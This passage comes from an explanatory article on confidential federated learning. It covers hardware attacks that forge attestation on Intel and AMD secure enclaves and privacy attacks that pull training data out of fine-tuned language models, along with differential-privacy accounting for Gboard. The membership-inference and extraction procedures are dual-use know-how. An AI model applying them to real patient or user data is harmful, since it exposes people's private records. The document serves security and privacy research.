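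TEE.fail extended WireTap to current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with simple soldering tools. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) puts the time the attack takes at three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts it at about 15.

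The consequences differ between Intel and AMD because the two companies keep their signing keys in different places. On Intel's chips, a protected program in main memory handles the provisioning key, which certifies the keys that sign SGX and TDX reports. The researchers extracted this key from machines that Intel's attestation rated as fully up to date, and could then sign any report they liked. According to the Ritual engineer's post, one forged TDX report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

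TEE.fail extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a standard cryptography library, running inside a confidential virtual machine on an AMD Zen 5 chip. Zen 5 hides ciphertext from the host's software, but the interposer reads it from the memory bus. TEE.fail didn't extract AMD's attestation key, which stays on a separate security processor. In an aggregator, however, the stolen signing key could be the one that the attestation report certifies. The attacker could then pose as the aggregator even though the report is genuine.

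The attack also undermined NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. With a forged TDX report, the researchers could present another computer's GPU attestation as their own and run the workload with no protection.

#### How the chipmakers replied

Intel (2025) said that its memory encryption isn't designed to protect against WireTap and Battering RAM, and it did not plan to add them to the public list of vulnerabilities. It recommended an optional integrity mode on newer Xeon chips, which helps against the redirection in Battering RAM. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025) on the DDR5 attack, which affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon chips and Xeon 6. It also told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the encryption. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP doesn't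 cover physical attacks.

The company that runs the software on a cloud machine usually owns the building too. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, the security model assumes that this company is trustworthy as the physical host but not as the operator of the hypervisor. In federated learning, phone users who rely on TEEs because they don't trust Google's administrators still have to trust Google to keep interposers out of its data centres. An AI company that sends a valuable model to a hospital's server has a similar problem, since the hospital's staff can open the server.

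### Does integrity survive a leak?

In their 2024 article on confidential federated learning, Guo and colleagues wrote that TEEs keep their integrity even when an attacker uses side channels. In *VerifiableFL*, the same four researchers argue that an attacker who can read a TEE's secrets can also break the integrity of its attestation, because many TEEs keep attestation keys in protected memory and an attacker who can read that memory can forge proofs.

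Both statements can be true because they use "integrity" in different senses. A side channel lets an attacker read data but not change it, so the program inside the TEE still adds up the updates correctly. But the client never sees that program run and has only the signed report to rely on. Once the signing key has leaked, the client can't tell whether the machine it has reached is running that program, even if another machine is running it correctly. The later statement is the one that matters to a remote client, and TEE.fail has since demonstrated it on Intel's hardware.

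The integrity-only exclaves that Guo and colleagues propose keep the key in hardware, which would have protected it from TEE.fail's method. But Milan's root seed was also supposed to be out of software's reach, so keeping the key in hardware helps only if the hardware protects it.

### Patch levels and revocation

A minimum patch level is still worth requiring. AMD has fixed several recent flaws in its firmware and microcode through updates. If a chip's root seed is safe, an attacker who exploits the old version can't produce the new version's key. The requirement fails when the attacker has the seed, or when the flaw is in the memory encryption of a fully updated machine.

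When somebody knows that a particular chip's key has leaked, the chipmaker can revoke that chip's certificate, and clients who check the revocation list will reject its reports. Sakurai notes that this can be slow, because someone has to report the compromise and the chipmaker then has to act. The organisation that owns the machines can move faster by publishing its own revocation list.

A report forged with a stolen key looks the same as a real one, so the theft may go unnoticed. An operator who has extracted a key from its own server has no reason to disclose it. Revoking one key doesn't stop the attacker from repeating the attack on another machine.

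### Knowing who holds the machine

An attestation report doesn't show where the machine is, which matters because physical attacks are much harder on a guarded server than on one in the attacker's home. According to the Ritual engineer's post, anyone can run Google Cloud's published firmware at home on suitable hardware and get a TDX report that looks like one from Google's data centre. The engineer recommends requiring a separate signed statement about who controls the hardware.

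Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* adds such a statement. Every major TEE has an identifier unique to its chip. The organisation that owns a machine signs a certificate for that identifier, and the client checks three things:

1. The attestation report is valid in the usual way.
2. The organisation's certificate is valid and hasn't been revoked.
3. The chip identifier is the same in both.

A key stolen from a different chip fails the extra check because the chipmaker's certificate ties that key to the wrong identifier. In Sakurai's tests, the check took about five milliseconds.

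Other schemes differ mainly in who signs. AMD lets registered cloud providers use a signing key that identifies them, and Intel has proposed a certificate of ownership for its own chips. Another design uses a separate security chip, which adds about 300 to 550 milliseconds to each check. The Proof of Cloud alliance keeps a shared registry, and each new entry requires a majority vote and evidence such as a member's visit to the machine.

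These schemes work against outsiders. If the hospitals listed the one chip their aggregator runs on, a key stolen from any other machine would be useless. But the schemes don't stop an owner from attacking its own listed machine, which an administrator could do remotely if the machine is a Milan server.

### Adding up updates that stay encrypted

The remaining option is to ensure that a broken TEE can reveal little. Google's analytics service from May 2026 does this with encryption that lets a server add values it can't read.

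A toy version with two-digit numbers shows the idea. Each hospital picks a secret random key, adds it to its value and drops any hundreds:

| Hospital | Value | Secret key | Encrypted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 55 | 67 |
| B | 20 | 81 | 1 |
| C | 28 | 30 | 58 |
| Sum, without hundreds | 60 | 66 | 26 |

The server adds the encrypted values and gets 26. If it learns that the keys add up to 66, it can subtract to get 26 − 66 = −40, then add back the missing hundred to get 60. This gives it the total without revealing any individual value.

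The server therefore needs the sum of the keys without ever seeing a single key. Gascón and Raykova describe how a small committee of clients provides it. Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues (2024), in *Willow*, set out a protocol with this structure in detail:

1. The committee's members jointly create a public key. Each member keeps one share of the private key.
2. A client encrypts its data with a fresh secret key, then encrypts that secret key with the committee's public key. It sends both to the server in one message and can go offline.
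3. The server adds up the encrypted data. Separately, it adds up the encrypted keys.
4. Verifiers check that the server counted each client at most once and didn't pass off a small subset as the total.
5. Enough committee members use their shares to decrypt the sum of the keys.
6. The server uses this sum to unlock the total. In Google's service, differential privacy noise masks the total before anyone can read it.

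Google's earlier protocols required phones to stay online for several rounds of messages, which limited their use. In the new scheme, only the committee has to reconnect, and its work doesn't grow with the length of the updates, because it decrypts short keys rather than the updates themselves. For updates with 100,000 entries, Bell-Clark and colleagues measured less than 500 kilobytes of upload and 0.4 seconds of server time per client.

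Clients must also prove that they know the key they have encrypted. Without this rule, a malicious client working with the server could add the encrypted keys of hospitals A and B and submit the negative of the result. The keys of A and B would cancel out, and the committee would unknowingly decrypt hospital C's key alone. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) corrects the original security proof, which required too weak a property from these proofs of knowledge. It also greatly reduces the computation needed for verification, so that checking a sum over eight million clients takes less than a second.

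#### What remains protected if the TEE fails

Google's service still runs the aggregation inside a TEE, which proves to clients that the server uses the published code. If an attacker breaks the TEE or forges its report, clients can no longer rely on that proof. But the attacker sees only encrypted contributions and a noisy total, because no server ever holds an individual contribution in readable form.

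The protection now depends on the committee. *Willow* assumes that fewer than half of the committee's members are corrupt and leaves open how to choose the members. An operator who filled most of the committee with fake phones (Sybils) could decrypt one person's contribution, so the method of choosing members must be as resistant to Sybils as the hardware was supposed to be. Sybils among the ordinary contributors are less of a problem as long as the total contains enough noise.

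#### What the scheme can't compute yet

The protocol computes sums, so it can produce counts and averages, including the plain average of clients' model updates, but it can't apply rules such as Krum that compare updates with one another. Gascón and Raykova say they are exploring a wider range of computations. The first announced use is measuring how well Android's on-device safety features work, not training a model.

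A server that can't read an update can't limit its size. A faulty or malicious client could submit a huge value, and *Willow* doesn't check for this, although its developers believe an existing technique would work with the protocol. *OPA* (2024), which presents a competing protocol, considers this a weakness and says it is unclear how to extend *Willow* to many rounds of training.

Google's Gboard training needs much more than a sum, including noise that is correlated between rounds. Ball, Bell-Clark and colleagues explain in *Secure Stateful Aggregation* that ordinary secure aggregation is a poor fit for correlated noise, and they propose a protocol designed for it. For now, Gboard depends on the hardware to protect uploads.

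*SCALE-FL* (Brody, Januszewicz and colleagues, 2026) combines the updates under encryption outside the TEE and gives the TEE only the total, which it can process unencrypted before differential privacy protects the output. The reported overhead is about 1% compared with ordinary federated learning. If the TEE fails, the attacker sees the exact total instead of a noisy one. That may be tolerable with millions of phones, but with three hospitals, an exact total lets B and C work out A's update, so A should add its own noise before encrypting its update.

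## What the trained model reveals after verified training

Even if the hardware is sound, nobody watches the aggregator's memory, and the reviewed program runs once on the agreed data, the hospitals still receive a trained model. Its parameters depend on the patients' records, and the TEE can't protect those parameters once they leave it.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a TEE as a black box that reveals only selected data. Here that data is the trained model, so privacy depends entirely on the program that trains it.

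Training makes a model better at predicting its training examples, and only some of that improvement carries over to new examples. Suppose the hospitals fine-tune a language model, which means they take one already trained on general text and continue training it on their letters. The fine-tuned model will usually assign a higher probability to a letter from the training data than to a similar letter that wasn't in it, and attackers can use that difference.

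### Testing whether a record was in the training data

In membership inference, the attacker has a record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. If the hospitals trained the model only on records of patients with HIV, confirming that a patient's record was used reveals that the patient has HIV.

The obvious test is to check how well the model predicts the record. It makes many mistakes, because any model finds some texts easy. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, correct for this by comparing the fine-tuned model with the public model it started from:

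1. The attacker runs the text through both models and notes the log-probability that each assigns to every token (a word or part of a word).
2. The attacker keeps only the tokens that the fine-tuned model failed to guess. Both models usually do well on the others, whether or not the text was in the training data.
3. For the remaining tokens, the attacker adds up all the increases in log-probability from the original model to the fine-tuned one, and separately all the decreases.
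4. If the increases divided by the decreases exceed a threshold, the attacker concludes that the text was in the training data.

If a letter has three such tokens, with changes of +0.9, +0.6 and −0.3, its score is 1.5/0.3 = 5. Another letter with changes of +0.4, −0.5 and −0.3 scores 0.5, so the first letter is more likely to be a member.

Ilić and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, after fine-tuning it on Wikipedia articles. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the texts outside the training data, the test identified 66.3% of the texts inside it, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier attack. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the new test still identified 14.0%.

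Detection depended heavily on the fine-tuning method. LoRA takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. On news articles, switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA reduced the detection rate at 1% false positives from 82.6% to 1.5% for GPT-2 and from 99.0% to 17.6% for the larger Llama 2.

None of these models came from federated training. Membership tests also tend to work badly on models trained on enormous web datasets, where one text has little influence. A model that a few hospitals trained with several passes over a small dataset would be more vulnerable.

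An operator who can see individual updates has a better attack. In *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) check whether a text's internal representation lies in the space spanned by one client's gradients. The attack's accuracy was close to 100% in most tests. An attested aggregator prevents this attack by hiding the gradients, but it doesn't prevent attacks on the released model.

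### Extracting memorised text

In an extraction attack, the attacker doesn't have the record and tries to get the model to produce it. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Yet Effective*, simulated five institutions fine-tuning a shared model on Chinese legal documents. One of them follows the protocol but wants personal details from another's documents:

1. The attacker finds the personal details in its own documents and takes the 50 tokens before each one. Similar wording probably comes before personal details in the other institutions' documents too.
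2. It gives each of these 71,006 prefixes to the shared model 15 times and collects the short continuations.
3. To measure success, the researchers count how many of the 8,870 details found only in the victim's documents appear at the start of a continuation.

Across five models, the attack recovered 19.7% to 30.7% of the details. A version that also used every shorter form of the prefixes, about three million in all, recovered 56.6%. The attack recovered mostly names, addresses and birthdays, and no medication records, which tend to be long passages that the model would have had to reproduce exactly.

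The 56.6% figure probably overstates what the federated training leaked. Only about one query in 9,000 produced a new detail, and an attacker without the victim's documents couldn't tell which answers were real. With 45 million attempts, a model that writes plausible birthdays will also get many right by chance.

The researchers' own checks give more reason for doubt. Masking the labelled personal details in the training data barely changed the result of the basic attack, from 22.9% to 22.7%. They also attacked one model before and after the federated training. Of the 2,483 details they extracted afterwards, they had also extracted 1,801 before the training.

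Hu and colleagues think that the original models had already seen some of these public documents, and that their labelling missed some details. They also tested two models that had not been pretrained on Chinese legal documents, which gave 23.0% and 26.4% after one round of federated training. Earlier exposure is therefore a less likely explanation for those two models, but lucky guesses are still possible.

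Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models*, found much lower rates with a different measure. They gave a model the openings of one client's texts and used a plagiarism detector to check whether its output matched another client's texts, including as a paraphrase. About 1.4% of the openings produced a match for dialogues and 0.05% for summaries. Federated training led to somewhat less memorisation than training on pooled data for summaries, and somewhat more for dialogues and question answering. Keeping the data at each hospital therefore doesn't seem to reduce memorisation by itself.

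Extraction can work on commercial services too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes using queries to recover long, nearly verbatim passages, and in a few cases whole books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorised heavily, so the results don't indicate the risk for an ordinary patient record.

### Comparing two released models

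Suppose some patients withdraw their consent, and the hospitals retrain the model from the same starting point without those patients' records. The new model contains nothing from those records, but anyone who kept the old model can compare the two and learn about the removed records from the differences.

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, turned this into an extraction attack. To choose each next token, the attacker calculates

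log q = log p_new + w·(log p_old − log p_new),

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities from the two models. A w above 1 exaggerates the difference between them. The attacker picks the token with the highest q, after excluding tokens that the old model considers extremely unlikely.

For example, suppose the attacker enters the beginning of a patient's letter, up to the diagnosis. The old model gives "flu" a probability of 40% and "asthma" 30%. The new model gives them 50% and 10%. With w = 2, q is proportional to p_old²/p_new, which is 0.32 for "flu" and 0.90 for "asthma". Both models give "flu" the higher probability, but comparing them correctly suggests that the diagnosis in the removed letter was asthma.

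The attacker had the first half of each removed text. On one benchmark, the old version of Phi-1.5, a small model, reproduced the second half exactly in 10.1% of cases, and comparing the old and new versions raised this to 22.4%. For Llama 2, the rate rose from 38.4% to 43.8%. The attacker doesn't need the models' weights if a service reveals token probabilities and the attacker saved those from the old version.

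Attestation doesn't prevent this, because both training runs can be exactly what the hospitals approved. With differential privacy, both releases count towards the privacy loss.

### Final models, intermediate models and queries

The attacks depend on what the attacker can see:

| What the attacker sees | Who usually sees it | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | users of a service | extract text; test membership if the answers include probabilities |
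| The final model's weights | clients, or anyone who downloads the model | query without limits, read exact probabilities, and fine-tune the model to bring out memorised details |
| The model after every round | clients that train locally; the operator, if the program releases these models | compare successive models to get each round's combined update |

Fine-tuning doesn't always help the attacker. In Hu and colleagues' study, fine-tuning the shared model on the attacker's own set of personal details raised the share recovered from 22.9% to 28.3% for one model but lowered it slightly for another.

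Intermediate models are most dangerous without noise, because the difference between two successive models then reveals the combined update, from which hospitals B and C can work out hospital A's update. In ordinary federated learning, each client needs the current model to train it, so only TEEs at the hospitals could hide it from hospital administrators. Google's newer design can keep intermediate models inside the server's TEEs.

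When training uses differential privacy, the benefit of hiding the intermediate models is less clear. The usual accounting for DP-SGD assumes that the attacker sees all of them. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) notes that this accounting is tight for such an attacker, so the bound on privacy loss cannot be lowered. One might expect a smaller privacy loss when only the final model is released.

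Hiding the intermediate models can limit privacy loss when the training problem is convex, meaning its loss has a simple bowl shape. *On the Inherent Privacy of Zeroth Order Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) summarises earlier proofs that, for these problems, further training steps add no privacy loss after an initial period if the intermediate models stay hidden.

Neural networks have non-convex losses, and Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, constructed a non-convex loss for which hiding the intermediate models doesn't improve privacy. A particular network may still leak less through its final model alone, but its developers can't report a smaller ε just because they kept the intermediate models secret. If the privacy accounting already covers every round, publishing those models doesn't weaken the formal guarantee.

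### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy limits how well any membership test can work. If the outcome of interest in the definition is "the test flags Alice", then

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

If ε = 1, δ = 10⁻¹⁰ and the attacker accepts a false positive rate of 1%, the true positive rate is at most 2.718 × 0.01 + 10⁻¹⁰, or about 2.7%. If 1,000 phones took part in training and another 1,000 didn't, an attacker who wrongly flags 10 of the phones that didn't take part can expect to correctly identify at most about 27 of those that did.

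The differential privacy bound holds for every membership test, including tests not yet invented, however much the attacker knows about the other participants. It can also show that a model wasn't private. The attack on GPT-2 identified 66.3% of the training texts at a 1% false positive rate, which would be impossible if the training had protected each text with an ε below about 4.2 and a negligible δ.

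The definition limits extraction in the same way. Suppose a model trained without Alice's phone would have a one-in-a-million chance of producing her address in response to some prompt. With her phone included and ε = 1, the chance is at most about 2.7 in a million. But if her address is also on a hundred other phones, the model might produce it even without her data, and the guarantee does not prevent that.

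All this assumes that the program adds the right noise and that nobody has used up the privacy budget again through extra runs.

### The Gboard results

In a rare comparison of privacy and usefulness in a real product, Daly and colleagues tested English language models on part of Gboard's user population, with 3.5 million devices in each group. The existing model had a privacy loss of ρ = 0.641, recalculated for the noise mechanism used in the new models. The best model from the TEE system had ρ = 0.215. The two performed about equally on typing speed and how often users changed the keyboard's suggestions. Training took three weeks for the new model and two months for the old one.

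The improvement came largely from better scheduling. The new system has all the uploads before training starts, so it can give every phone the same number of turns and space them far apart. In 5,000 rounds of the old system, a phone could take part up to eight times, compared with three in the new one. To reach a ρ of 0.232 over those rounds, the old system would have needed a noise multiplier of 9.54 instead of 5.16.

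Converting ρ to ε as before gives values that look much less reassuring:

| | Existing model | TEE-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy loss ρ | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 | 3.7 |
| ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives, calculated from ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | 99.98% | 99.1% |
| The same limit, calculated from ρ for Gaussian noise | 11.6% | 4.7% |

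At ε = 4.7, e^ε × 1% is more than 100%, so the formula above gives no limit. The 99.1% in the table comes from applying the definition to the opposite outcome, that the test doesn't flag Alice. Someone who knew only the converted ε couldn't rule out an almost perfect test.

The actual guarantee is much stronger, because converting ρ to a single pair of ε and δ throws most of it away. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, give the exact limit for Gaussian noise:

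true positive rate ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(false positive rate) + √(2ρ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Gboard's training uses Gaussian noise, so this formula should apply. Even without that assumption, the definition of zCDP limits the true positive rate to about 6% for the new model and 16% for the old one.

Terada and colleagues studied the 2020 US Census, whose published ε of 19.61 had alarmed some researchers. They found that, at a 1% false positive rate, the Census Bureau's original guarantee is as strong as pure differential privacy (δ = 0) at an ε of 4.25. By the same measure, Gboard's new model corresponds to an ε of about 1.6 and the old one to about 2.5.

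Values of ε are also hard to compare when δ differs. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) points out that a mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The paper recommends reporting one number based on the Gaussian limit instead.

For Alice, a ρ of 0.215 means that an attacker who accepts a 1% false positive rate has at most a 4.7% chance of detecting that her phone took part, compared with 1% from random guessing. This bound holds even if the attacker has every released model and knows everyone else's data. At a ρ of 0.58, the limit in Google's example policy, the attacker's chance is at most 10.6%.

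### Devices, people, records and groups

These figures apply to one phone. If Alice takes part with two phones, her ρ can be four times as large, which raises the limit from 4.7% to 15.5%.

The choice of unit can matter even more in a hospital. Suppose a program protects each record so that an attacker with a 1% false positive rate can detect it at most 1.7% of the time. The same attacker could then detect a patient with 20 records up to 95% of the time. The program should therefore group each patient's records and cap their combined effect, which also requires the hospitals to recognise patients who have visited more than one of them.

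Differential privacy doesn't hide facts about groups. If the model learns that people who worked at a certain factory often develop a lung disease, an insurer can use this against Alice, who worked there, whether or not her record was in the training data. The guarantee limits only the difference her own participation makes. Likewise, if hundreds of employees type the name of a secret project on their phones, a keyboard model may learn to suggest it, because their contributions are limited individually but can add up to a large effect.

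### What the remedies cost

Differential privacy reduces accuracy by an amount that depends heavily on the number of participants. One of Gboard's training runs used a noise multiplier of 5.16 and 6,500 contributions per round, so the noise in each parameter of the average update was about 0.08% of the cap on a contribution. If three hospitals used the same multiplier to hide each hospital's entire contribution, the noise would be 1.7 times the cap, and the model would probably learn very little. Hospitals can get much closer to Gboard's number of contributions by protecting individual patients, of whom they have thousands, but the model may then still reveal facts about a hospital as a whole.

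Even Gboard's good results are for small models. Google had used the new system only for models of up to 10 million parameters, whereas the version of Llama 2 that Ilić and colleagues attacked has seven billion.

Releasing only the final model doesn't reduce accuracy, but it makes problems harder to notice. If training starts to go wrong in round 200, the developers can find out only if the attested program tests the model and releases the results. Those results also depend on the data, so they may need added noise.

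The hospitals could also keep the final model in a TEE and allow access only through queries. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (Kassem, Banks et al., 2025) proposes machine-readable policies that could control access to a model and require it to run in a TEE. Restricting the model this way stops outsiders from fine-tuning it or copying it for later comparison. But users need a connection, somebody has to pay for the servers, and outside researchers can't examine the weights. This would suit a diagnostic tool better than a keyboard, which has to suggest words even when the phone is offline.

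Apple, Google and Meta already run language models in TEEs or similar environments to keep users' requests private, but the models' answers can still reveal training data. A service can make attacks harder by returning only text, because the tests by Ilić and colleagues and by Wu, Pang and colleagues need token probabilities. However, if the service samples its answers at random, an attacker can estimate those probabilities by repeating a question. For a word with a probability of 10%, 10,000 answers give an estimate with a typical error of 0.3 percentage points.

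Query limits make extraction harder, but they also hinder legitimate heavy users. They have to be strict to stop extraction. When Hu and colleagues cut the number of prefixes to 10,000, the attack still recovered 11% to 13% of a victim's details. A membership test on a single record needs only one query if the service returns probabilities, and an attacker who can open many accounts may avoid the limits altogether.

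Of these remedies, only differential privacy quantifies what an attacker can learn. The others are useful additions to it, particularly when the permitted privacy loss is large.

### What attestation could certify about the model

An ordinary attestation report contains no information about how much a model reveals. Unless the report or the policy behind it contains a privacy bound, a client who accepts the report learns nothing about the privacy of the output.

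In Google's system, the access policy limits ρ, which gives the client an indirect bound on privacy loss. This bound is useful for deciding whether a phone should upload. A hospital that receives a finished model from someone else would also want to know that particular model's privacy loss.

The training program could provide this by writing a short statement and including its hash in the attestation report's REPORT_DATA field. With invented hashes, it might look like this:

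```
{
  "model":              "d3a0...",
  "program":            "a41f...",
  "rho":                0.215,
  "unit":               "device",
  "max_participations": 3,
  "released":           "final model and checkpoints",
  "data_used":          "uploads 7c19..."
}
```

The recipient hashes the model, compares the result with the first entry, and checks the report's signature and measurement as usual. The unit of privacy is as important as the value of ρ. In *We Need a Standard* (2025), a study of what a privacy label should contain, the information experts considered essential included the unit, the mechanism and the deployment model as well as ε and δ.

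Kassem and colleagues' policies could require such a statement before anyone may use the model. Somebody would still have to review the code that calculates ρ. The statement would also cover only one training job, so the recipient couldn't calculate the total privacy loss from all jobs that used the same uploads unless the statements for the other jobs were public too.
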